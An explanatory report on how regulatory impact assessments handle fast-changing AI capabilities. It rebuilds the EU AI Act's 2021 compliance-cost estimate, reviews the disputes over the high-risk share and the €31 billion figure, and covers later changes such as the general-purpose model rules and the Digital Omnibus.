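# Regulatory impact assessment of AI rules when capabilities change faster than the appraisal

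## How rules are appraised and how long it takes

A regulatory impact assessment, usually called a regulatory impact analysis in the United States, is an official study that a government makes before it adopts a rule. It sets out the problem, the options for dealing with it, and the effects officials expect from each option. Much of it consists of predictions, such as how many firms will have to comply, what compliance will cost each of them, and how much harm the rule will prevent. For a rule about stair rails, a prediction made five years before the rule applies is probably still usable, but AI changes much faster, so an estimate can be out of date before the first company has to comply.

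The appraisal cycle runs from gathering evidence for a rule until the rule applies and officials have reviewed it. The main obligations of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will first apply more than six and a half years after the estimates were published.

### From problem to monitoring plan

The steps are much the same everywhere, and the AI Act gives an example of most of them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a summary of its assessment, the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), with the draft law in April 2021.

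Analysts start by describing the problem and explaining why markets and existing law will not fix it. The Commission named risks to safety and fundamental rights, and authorities' difficulty in enforcing existing law against AI systems. It expected these problems to lead to legal uncertainty, low public trust and differing national rules.

Analysts next set the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. People often mistake it for a description of the present. If companies would have tested their hiring software anyway, neither the cost of testing nor the benefit of catching errors is due to the rule.

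Analysts then compare options against the baseline. The Commission considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk AI systems only, the same requirements plus voluntary codes of conduct for everyone else, and binding requirements for all AI. It preferred high-risk requirements plus voluntary codes. (A high-risk AI system, under the Act, is one in a listed use or product that must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban.)

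Cost-benefit analysis adds up the effects of an option in money to see whether gains exceed losses. Costs are usually easier to price than benefits. Under the Standard Cost Model, a common method in Europe, an official estimates the hours of compliance work and multiplies them by an hourly wage. Officials often describe benefits such as fewer wrongful rejections or more public trust only in words. The Commission's summary, for example, gives compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025 but describes the benefits without pricing them.

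Costs tend to arrive early and benefits late, so analysts convert both into today's money. With benefits B and costs C in year t, and a yearly discount rate r, the net present value is

NPV = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

At a rate of 3%, preventing €100 million of harm ten years from now counts as about €74 million today.

The analyst then runs sensitivity tests, changing an uncertain number and recomputing to see whether the preferred option is still the best. How useful a test is depends on the range the analyst tries. A range of 20% up or down is informative for hourly wages, but almost useless for the price of running an AI model if that price halves every few months.

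The last step is a plan for monitoring and review. In 2021 the Commission promised that, five years after the framework became applicable, it would publish a report on how the framework was working. If the final Act had kept that interval, counting from August 2026, the report would have been due in 2031, ten years after the estimates it was meant to check.

### Where capability enters the calculation

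Nobody types "capability" into the spreadsheet as a number. It comes in through other numbers. In its simplest form, the yearly net benefit of an AI rule is

N × (s × h − c)

where N is the number of systems the rule covers, h is the harm an average covered system would do in the baseline, s is the share of that harm the rule prevents, and c is the compliance cost per system. Every one of these can move when models improve.

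For N, the Commission assumed in 2021 that between 5% and 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with safety components in transport and other infrastructure. The number of systems covered can grow even if the list of uses stays the same. A company that wanted a CV sorter in 2021 had to buy one or hire engineers. Today someone in the personnel department can set one up with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which others can build into their products. The wording of the law therefore does not fix N, which also depends on how capable and cheap such models become.

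The harm term h can rise or fall as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes per decision, but people trust it with more decisions and more important ones, and a malicious user can do more with it. The share s also changes, since a test designed for one generation of models may miss the failures of the next. The cost c includes both computing and people's time, which do not rise and fall together.

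All of this depends on the baseline. An analyst who assumes that AI in five years will be roughly the same as today's has already chosen values for N and h, perhaps without noticing.

### Who checks the numbers, and what they can stop

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the more important draft rules of federal agencies. An agency generally cannot publish such a rule until the review ends. OIRA can also return a draft for more work, but it rarely does. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, put the share of rules it returns at under 1% and the share that agencies withdraw during review at about 6%. Staff at OIRA and the agency settle most disagreements by editing the text. OIRA does not review acts of Congress or state laws.

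The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, reviews an impact assessment before the Commission issues the draft law. Officials normally have to redo the assessment after a negative opinion, although the commissioners can decide to proceed anyway. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment report accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Accelerator Act*, for instance, contains a negative opinion and another that let officials proceed but required them to revise the report.

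Since April 2026, only major new laws and substantial revisions have needed a full assessment and a qualified opinion from the board. A "targeted" change gets a lighter assessment and only a recommendation, and in the most urgent cases a commissioner can waive the assessment. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) argues that more proportionate procedures will let the Commission assess more of its proposals, after a year in which it pushed several through under urgency procedures. Alberto Alemanno objects in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Commission decides how each proposal is classified and that the board has no say on whether a claim of urgency is justified. His objection is especially strong for AI, because officials can nearly always cite a recent development as a reason to hurry.

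In Britain the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel, publishes an opinion on whether the evidence in an assessment is fit for purpose. A poor rating embarrasses the minister, but the committee cannot stop a bill.

All of these bodies do their checking before a rule takes effect. None can halt a rule on the ground that its estimates, though reasonable when officials made them, are now out of date.

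### The AI Act's calendar

| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes the proposal and its assessment | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for the listed high-risk uses | 63 |
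| 2 December 2027 | New date for the listed high-risk uses | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 87 |

ChatGPT arrived almost exactly halfway between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. The Commission's draft had sorted AI by risk and use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline records that the Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments) made several changes during the negotiations, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models. The 2021 estimates were therefore based on a different text and an earlier technology.

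Technical standards took longer still. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards largely determine what compliance work involves. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, a deadline it later extended to August 2025. The bodies missed both dates, and the first standard came out in October 2026. Officials therefore had to estimate compliance costs in 2021 before the standards had been written.

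*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved the high-risk dates, partly because the standards were delayed. It is dated 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the original deadline.

### How fast the technology moves in the meantime

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is one of the better-measured trends. Roodman and Bye (2026) measured it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games of skill, at different dates over about three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with an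 OpenAI model from January 2025. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

If costs change 13-fold a year, a cost assumption that is 30 months old is off by a factor of 13^2.5, or about 600. Thirty months is well under half the time between the AI Act's proposal and the new date for its high-risk rules.

The factor of 600 is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, which gives a factor between 56 and 316 over 30 months. It also cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another, or by factors of about 3,000 and 19 over 30 months. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached performance level falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slowed no further, an official's cost estimate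 for something AI had already been doing for two years would be too high by a factor of about 50 after 30 months. They acknowledge that benchmark questions are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Which of these estimates is right hardly matters for appraisal, because even the lowest, a factor of 19, is far larger than the change covered by a sensitivity test that moves costs by a fifth or a half.

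Which price the official has in mind matters more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it came out on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write. Its successor, Fable 5.2, launched ten weeks later at $8 and $40. The price of using one company's top general-release model therefore fell by a fifth, while what the money bought changed a great deal.

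*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do paid freelance work from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The human professionals had needed 28.9 hours on average, and half the projects had cost $200 or more. An AI agent got the same brief and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

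Thirteen months later the figure was 41.3%, scored by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, so more than half of the rise came between two releases ten weeks apart. An official who wrote in October 2025 that AI could not yet do most freelance projects would still be narrowly right, but a baseline that assumed the figure would stay at 2.5% for even two years would already be wrong.

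Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with other people and work whose results take time to judge, so 41.3% is not the share of remote jobs that AI can take over. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from 17 November 2026 in which Fable 5.2 and five other models tried real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Results on the freelance projects jumped, but the best score on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks has climbed in a fairly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Two careful analysts will end up with very different baselines if one extrapolates from the index and the other from the freelance projects.

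A hypothetical example shows how this affects an appraisal. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 systems and annually requires, for each system, 10,000 automated test questions at 30 cents per question and 100 hours of staff work at $50 an hour. Compliance costs $8,000 per system. If the rule prevents $6,000 of harm per system, its costs exceed its benefits by $2 million a year, and it fails the cost-benefit test. If the price per question then falls to 0.04 cents, testing costs drop from $3,000 to $4 per system, compliance costs fall to $5,004, and the rule has a net benefit of about $1 million. If cheap models have meanwhile raised the number of covered systems to 10,000, the net benefit is about $10 million. If better models have also halved the preventable harm per system, the rule has a net cost of about $20 million.

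The 750-fold error in the price of a question changed the total cost per system by less than 40%, because the staff hours did not change. A Standard Cost Model calculates nearly all costs as hours times wages, so falling AI prices have little effect until AI starts doing the staff's work. The Remote Labor Index is evidence that this has begun. The results in the example vary more with the number of systems and the size of the harm, and nobody has a trend line for either that is as good as the one for prices.

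### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology gets harder to regulate while regulators wait for better numbers. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say where. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and change is slow and expensive. General-purpose AI models went through both stages within a single appraisal cycle. In April 2021 the Commission could have written almost any rule for them without upsetting an established business, but it had little reason to think it needed one. When the Parliament and the Council wrote the chapter on these models, the products were already on the market and their makers had a great deal to lose.

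## The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the full document behind the summary published with the draft law, takes about three pages to calculate the Commission's figure of €100 million to €500 million. Most of the numbers on those pages come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Commission had ordered from two consultancies and CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Readers can use the two documents to rebuild the estimate and see which inputs were measured and which were assumed.

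### Risk tiers and options

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, those in the uses and products the Act lists, are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy. The next tier carries only disclosure duties. The maker of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves nearly all other systems unregulated.

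Most of the law is about the high-risk tier. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on it in the final Act, compared with one on banned practices, one on transparency and six on general-purpose AI.

The assessment gives these maximum costs in 2025 for the five options:

| Option | Rules | Compliance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
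| 2 | Separate laws for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Binding requirements for high-risk AI | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ (chosen) | As option 3, plus voluntary codes of conduct | As option 3, rising to €3 billion if every other provider joins a code | Slightly above €100 million |
| 4 | Binding requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

Officials argued that binding rules for high-risk AI would raise trust where people most needed it, and that extending the rules to other AI systems would add little. For those other systems, they preferred codes of conduct to a label, which they thought would be too complicated for small firms and easy to confuse with the CE mark on regulated products. Industry would write the codes, and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce them.

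Options 3 and 4 impose the same duties on each system they cover. Option 4 costs so much more only because it covers all systems, while officials assumed that option 3 would cover 5% to 15% of them. That assumption therefore strongly influenced both the choice between the two options and the headline figure.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, with task times from a standard German government table and a Eurostat wage rate of €32 an hour. The table below shows the Commission's calculation from there, and the third column repeats it without rounding.

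| Step | Published | Unrounded | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost of an average system | €170,000 | €170,000 | Assumption |
| Training data | €2,763 | €2,763 | 86 hours at €32 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | €4,390 | 37 hours at €32, plus €3,200 for extra staff |
| Information for users | €3,627 | €3,627 | 113 hours at €32 |
| Total per system | About €10,000 | €10,780 | Sum |
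| After deducting work firms would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 | €6,859 | 36% allowance, from a model |
| As a share of development cost | 4–5% | 4.0% | Division |
| All AI in the EU, 2025 | About €3 billion | €2.6 billion | Market forecast of €65 billion |
| High-risk AI only | €100–500 million | €131–393 million | Assumed share of 5–15% |

The arithmetic is correct, and the rounding mostly raises the estimated cost slightly. The inputs are less reliable. The wage rate is a real statistic, but the task times come from a table made for general administrative work. The contractors themselves decided which tasks applied and how difficult they were, then checked the results in workshops with industry. The €170,000 figure for what the contractors call a hypothetical average system is $200,000 converted into euros. The Commission acknowledged that real systems range from very cheap to very expensive.

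The allowance for work firms would do anyway rests mostly on assumptions, despite its apparent precision. Renda and colleagues assumed that the IT industry, the best prepared, would already be doing half of what the law required. They ranked the other sectors by their data use in 2016, adjusted for growth since, and assumed that those behind would catch up over time. This gives an allowance of about 10% in 2022, the year they expected the law to pass, and 36% in 2025. The 36% figure therefore depends on firms spending three years learning the rules. The Act passed only in 2024, and the standards firms were supposed to learn came even later.

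The Commission may also have deducted some of the same work twice. It left the fourth requirement, robustness and accuracy, out of the total, reasoning that any competent firm already makes sure its product works. That requirement costs €10,733 per system, or 37% of the cost of all five, so dropping it alone saves about as much as the contractors' 36% allowance. The Commission then applied the allowance to the remaining requirements. This could be defended on the grounds that the contractors based the allowance on experience with data, which has more to do with data and documentation than with accuracy testing. Without the second deduction, the unrounded total would be about €210 million to €620 million.

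The headline figure leaves out the fifth requirement, human oversight, for a different reason. It counts only suppliers' costs, and the companies that use a system pay for oversight. The Commission estimated that cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user. Dividing a market of €65 billion by €170,000 per system gives about 382,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. If each had a single user, oversight would cost roughly €100 million to €460 million a year, nearly as much as everything in the headline figure. The total would rise with the number of users, because 500 employers using the same CV sorter would each have to oversee it.

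It is also unclear whether firms would pay the other costs once or every year. Renda and colleagues describe them as annual costs of one product, while the Commission treated them as a fixed cost of each new application. If the costs are annual, firms would pay in 2025 for every system still in use, not just those built that year. In the contractors' higher forecast, EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 totals 2.7 times the 2025 figure.

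The Commission separately estimated the cost of verification, meaning proof that a system complies. Where an outside body has to review a product's documents, it expected the review to take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. Renda and colleagues had estimated that certification through a somewhat different procedure would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system.

### The 17% and the €31 billion

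The much larger numbers from the 2021 debate come from the same study. Adding up the costs of all five requirements, without deducting anything for work firms already do, gives €29,277 per system, or 17.22% of €170,000.

Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Readers can reproduce the €31 billion from the contractors' higher forecast, in which the EU spends €182 billion on AI from 2021 to 2025; 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion.

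CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) mainly objects that Mueller applied the 17% to all AI, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, and assumed that firms were not already doing any of the required work. Both objections are right. With the contractors' allowance for existing work and their assumption that 10% of systems would be high-risk, the five-year total falls from €31 billion to about €2.4 billion.

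Mueller replied, through Tech Monitor, that the 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't justify the estimate, because the law lists particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetabling software. Even if 35% were the right share, the €31 billion would fall to €11 billion.

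Mueller had a better argument about existing work. He asked why the law was needed if firms already did what it required. A Commission spokesperson answered that people's safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. That may be true, but work that companies would have done anyway should be excluded from both the costs and the benefits of the law. The Commission subtracted it from the costs but could not subtract it from the benefits, because it had never quantified them.

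The dispute about quality management systems was harder to settle. A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and the draft law required every provider of high-risk AI to have one. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run. The setup alone would cost more than building the average AI system. Mueller added the higher setup estimate to the annual running cost and warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one product.

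According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left out the cost of quality management because most companies that make AI systems already have it, so including the cost would be misleading. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells software for sorting CVs. Mueller replied that if the Commission was sure of this, it should offer to reimburse any company that did have to pay.

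How much this matters depends on how many firms would have to set up quality management from nothing, which neither side had counted. If one in ten of the 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems came from such a firm, each a different one, the set-up would cost between €370 million and €1.9 billion. A fairly small exception to the Commission's rule of thumb could cost more than its entire estimate.

The €31 billion figure is still used despite the rebuttal. It appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that cites research from 2025 and lists the Commission's support study first in its references.

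### How many systems are high-risk?

Nobody knows yet what compliance will cost, because the high-risk obligations do not apply until December 2027. Even then, finding out whether officials usually underestimate costs would require comparing many rules. But some of the assessment's inputs can be checked now, starting with the share of AI systems that are high-risk.

The Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications should fall into the high-risk category. It based this range on the category being meant for "exceptional circumstances", not on a count. Officials wrote that they could not be precise because the legislator had not yet decided the list of high-risk uses.

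Two years later, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (Liebl and Klein, 2023) classified 106 AI systems under the drafts of the Act then being negotiated. Liebl and Klein work at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. They drew the systems from a public library of business uses, covering ten company functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. They found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones, and one that the law might ban. They could not classify the other 42 (40%), often because the draft did not define terms such as "safety component". The share of high-risk systems in their sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

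Here is what those shares do to the Commission's estimate if everything else stays the same, starting from its rounded €3 billion for all AI:

| High-risk share | Source | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low | €150 million |
| 15% | Commission, high | €450 million |
| 18% | Liebl and Klein, clear cases | €540 million |
| 35% | Mueller, by sector | €1.05 billion |
| 58% | Liebl and Klein, with all unclear cases | €1.74 billion |
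| 100% | Option 4 | €3 billion |

The Commission was nearly right if the figure is 18%, but at 58% its chosen option would cost more than half as much as regulating everything, and the cost argument for choosing it over option 4 would be considerably weaker.

The share of systems that are high-risk is probably closer to 18%. Liebl and Klein report that, in their discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed like they could end up as low-risk. They also expected that a company in doubt would treat its system as high-risk, and so pay the compliance costs even if the law didn't require it to. Article 6(3) of the final Act added an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, which should reduce the share further.

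The 18% figure is itself sensitive to the sample. Nine of the 19 high-risk systems were in human resources, which supplied only ten of the 106 systems. Excluding human resources reduces the share to 10 out of 96, in the middle of the Commission's range. However, the sample included nothing from medicine, schools or public administration, where one would expect to find many high-risk systems. The Commission's calculation also requires the share of spending rather than the share of systems. If high-risk systems cost more than average to build, they account for more of the market than their number suggests.

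A larger study from 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appears to find a bigger problem. It covers 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models classified each product by vote, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, and the study concludes that the Commission's range does not apply to German start-ups.

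That conclusion goes too far, because the study counts firms, while the Commission was counting systems. A start-up with one high-risk product and three harmless ones is counted as high-risk. The 628 firms had 2,451 uses of AI, about four each, so the 142 high-risk firms show only that at least about 6% of the uses were high-risk. The real figure is probably higher, but the data are compatible with the Commission's 5–15%. The study also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3) because there was no official guidance on it.

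The models had put another 55 start-ups in the high-risk group, but human reviewers moved them out, which changed the results considerably. Experts' judgements can differ too. In Hauer, Krafft and colleagues' *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), only the computer scientists on the team recognised some of the high-risk systems, and only the lawyers recognised others. In July 2026, more than five years after officials estimated the share of high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comment, so companies had no final official guide to which systems counted as high-risk.

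### The size of the market

The €65 billion is a market-research forecast. Renda and colleagues picked two forecasts of the world market, one published in 2018 and one in 2020, and filled in the years between by assuming exponential growth. They assigned the EU 22% of the total because that was its share of AI software.

| EU spending on AI (€ billion) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
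| Higher forecast | 10.7 | 15.5 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 66.3 |
| Lower forecast | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 20.4 | 31.7 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of three for 2020, which had ended before the study was published. The contractors thought the higher forecast more likely because it was more recent and accounted for the pandemic. The Commission used the higher forecast for its "maximum" estimate. Using the lower forecast would halve every total in this section that is based on the €65 billion figure.

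It is hard to tell which forecast was more accurate, because the study uses "market size" and "investment" for the same thing, and statistics on AI investment usually measure something else. For example, the German start-ups in the 2026 study had raised about €2.6 billion in total by July 2024, a small fraction of either forecast for the EU in 2024 alone. But that figure excludes the other 26 EU countries and everything established companies spend on AI, so it is little help in judging whether the forecasts were too high.

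An error in the estimated size of the AI market also has little effect on whether the rule is worth its cost. If twice as many companies buy AI, compliance costs double, but so does the harm the rule could prevent.

### How officials expected AI to develop

The assessment gives one page to how the problem would evolve without a law. Officials expected more companies to publish ethics principles that nobody could enforce, and thought the public might turn against AI. Better techniques for making algorithms transparent and fair might help, but unevenly. They wrote that as AI spread into more sectors, the problems would apply to "an ever-growing share of citizens' life". A survey had found that 42% of European businesses used at least one AI technology, and officials thought the share would exceed half within two years.

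This forecast covers how widely people would use AI, but not what AI would be able to do, and it doesn't mention large models that other companies would adapt to thousands of uses. The opening chapter calls AI a "general-purpose technology", but in the economist's sense of a technology used across the economy, like steam or electricity. A footnote in the same chapter adds that most AI systems in use were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions a programmer had written. That may well have been true, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the assessment appeared. GPT-3 was a language model that could write, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task.

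The full document includes slightly more on benefits than its summary. A footnote cites a European Parliament estimate that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion and 4.6 million jobs to the economy by 2030. Even 1% of that sum would be several times the official compliance cost, but the cost can't be subtracted from the benefit because the two were measured against different baselines. The Parliament compared a common framework with a patchwork of national laws, while the Commission assumed there would be no national laws. Officials pointed out that, compared with the patchwork, the AI Act might even have saved companies money, because they would otherwise have had to comply with several laws.

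The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a first version of the assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. Officials revised it substantially, and the board gave a positive opinion in March 2021. The version they published a month later still included the 5–15% estimate without a count to support it.

### Mistakes and surprises

Officials could have avoided some of the weaknesses in 2021 without predicting how AI would develop. They could have classified a hundred AI systems under their own draft, as Liebl and Klein later did using a public library of examples. They could also have included the cost of human oversight in the headline figure, shown how the estimate would change if one firm in ten lacked a quality management system, and measured costs and benefits against the same baseline.

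Renda and colleagues expected the law to pass in 2022, and both the Commission and Mueller calculated costs for 2025. No high-risk obligation applied that year, so the only cost was that of any early preparation.

The cost estimate also did not account for cheap general-purpose models. The contractors cautioned that it was hard to predict whether businesses would build their own AI or rely on systems that someone else had already trained. They also noted that a company building on someone else's system would pay more or less depending on whether that system was already certified. But the calculation uses one average system, at €170,000, and includes no scenario in which companies start from a ready-made model.

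Such a scenario would have greatly changed the result. Suppose a ready-made model cuts the average cost of developing a system to €17,000, while the market stays at €65 billion. There would then be ten times as many systems, and compliance, at €6,859 each, would equal 40% of the development cost instead of 4%. With 5% to 15% of systems in the high-risk tier, total compliance costs would be between €1.3 billion and €3.9 billion. If the same models also did nine-tenths of the compliance work, the total would fall back to €131–393 million.

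## Changes to the AI Act made without an impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 calculation left out ready-made models, and nobody redid it when the Parliament and the Council added rules for those models to the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed many amendments to the Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI and published no impact assessment for them. Cost estimates exist for both sets of changes, with enough detail for readers to check most of the arithmetic.

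### General-purpose models

Under a 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments to a Commission draft only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

The Council came closest to requiring an assessment of the rules for general-purpose AI. Under the Council's position of December 2022, adopted less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the Commission would have held a consultation and carried out a detailed impact assessment before deciding how to apply the high-risk requirements to such systems. Six months later the Parliament adopted Article 28b, which put duties directly into the law. The maker of a general-purpose model would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, document and register it, and run a quality management system.

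The final Act, agreed in December 2023, contains neither Article 28b nor the Council's plan. It requires documentation for most general-purpose models, and risk evaluations only for those trained with the most computing power. None of the three institutions appears to have published an impact assessment of any of these versions. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the omnibus, acknowledges that the 2021 assessment did not cover duties added in the negotiations. It cites the duty to train staff in using AI as an example and gives no cost for the rules on general-purpose models.

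### The Future Society's estimate

The best-known cost estimate came from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, just before the last round of negotiations. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the strictest version under negotiation, for models of different sizes. It measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

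| Training compute | Investment per model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | 0.22% |
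| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, internal evaluation takes five extra staff three months, at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen this work by a third. Outside experts cost $3,000 a day. The chance that a model fails its first external evaluation and needs another rises from 10% for the smallest model to 90% for the largest. Most of the €360,000 is the €330,000 that the Commission's contractors had estimated for setting up a quality management system.

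The percentages fall so steeply because total compliance costs don't double between the smallest and the largest model, while investment rises 33-fold.

The investment figures are on the high side because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of 25,000 chips as a cost of GPT-4, although a company can use the same chips for its next model. It argued that the real obstacle is raising the money for the chips. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were assigned to GPT-4, compliance costs would rise from 0.22% to 1.2% of the investment, which is still small.

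The estimate is less reliable for small developers because it assumes staff costs of €41 million a year for every model, regardless of size. If a start-up trained a 10^24 FLOP model with a €4 million team and €2 million of hardware and energy, the same compliance work would cost 14% as much as the model. This objection applies more to Article 28b than to the final Act, which does not require evaluations for most models of that size.

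The Future Society also left out the cost of delay. If evaluation delays the release of a €457 million model by a month, and the money could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the delay costs about €3.8 million. That is nearly four times the estimated total compliance cost for GPT-4.

Some of these assumptions don't match practice in 2025 and 2026 well. The Future Society expected the internal evaluation of a 10^26 model to take more than five months, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart. A company on that schedule has to evaluate several models at once or do the work much faster. Under the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, makers of the largest models are also expected to keep assessing risks after release, so the cost is no longer well described as a single payment per model.

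Even so, the conclusion is unlikely to change for the largest companies. If a developer released five models a year, and compliance for each cost ten times The Future Society's highest estimate, the total would be about €71 million a year, less than 4% of the investment in one 10^26 model. Companies do not publish what they spend on compliance, so outsiders cannot check this properly.

The duties may not be worth having even if they cost little relative to investment. The Future Society recommended stricter rules than those then under negotiation, but it did not estimate how much harm they would prevent, which an impact assessment would have had to attempt.

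### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The delay arose mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not named the authorities that were to enforce the Act and approve the outside bodies that check some systems. Changes in AI had little to do with it. According to the final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the late standards and missing authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

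The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), explains in one short paragraph why the Commission did no impact assessment. It describes the amendments as "technical in nature" and intended to improve the efficiency of rules that politicians had already agreed on. It adds that there were no policy options an assessment could meaningfully test and compare.

The Parliament and the Council then found several. The table compares the proposal with the law they adopted and lists the yearly savings the Commission had claimed.

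| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a limit | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 | €68–204 million |
| AI literacy (staff knowing how to use AI) | Governments encourage it; companies have no duty | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any particular level | €222.75 million |
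| Registration of systems exempted from the high-risk tier | Abolished | Kept, with a shorter form | €148,500 |
| Firms slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized | Get some of the same relief as smaller firms | Same | €2.5 million |
| Supervision of some AI built on general-purpose models | Moves to the EU's AI Office | Same, with more exceptions | €3.7 million |
| AI in machinery | No general exemption | Moves to the machinery law | None given |
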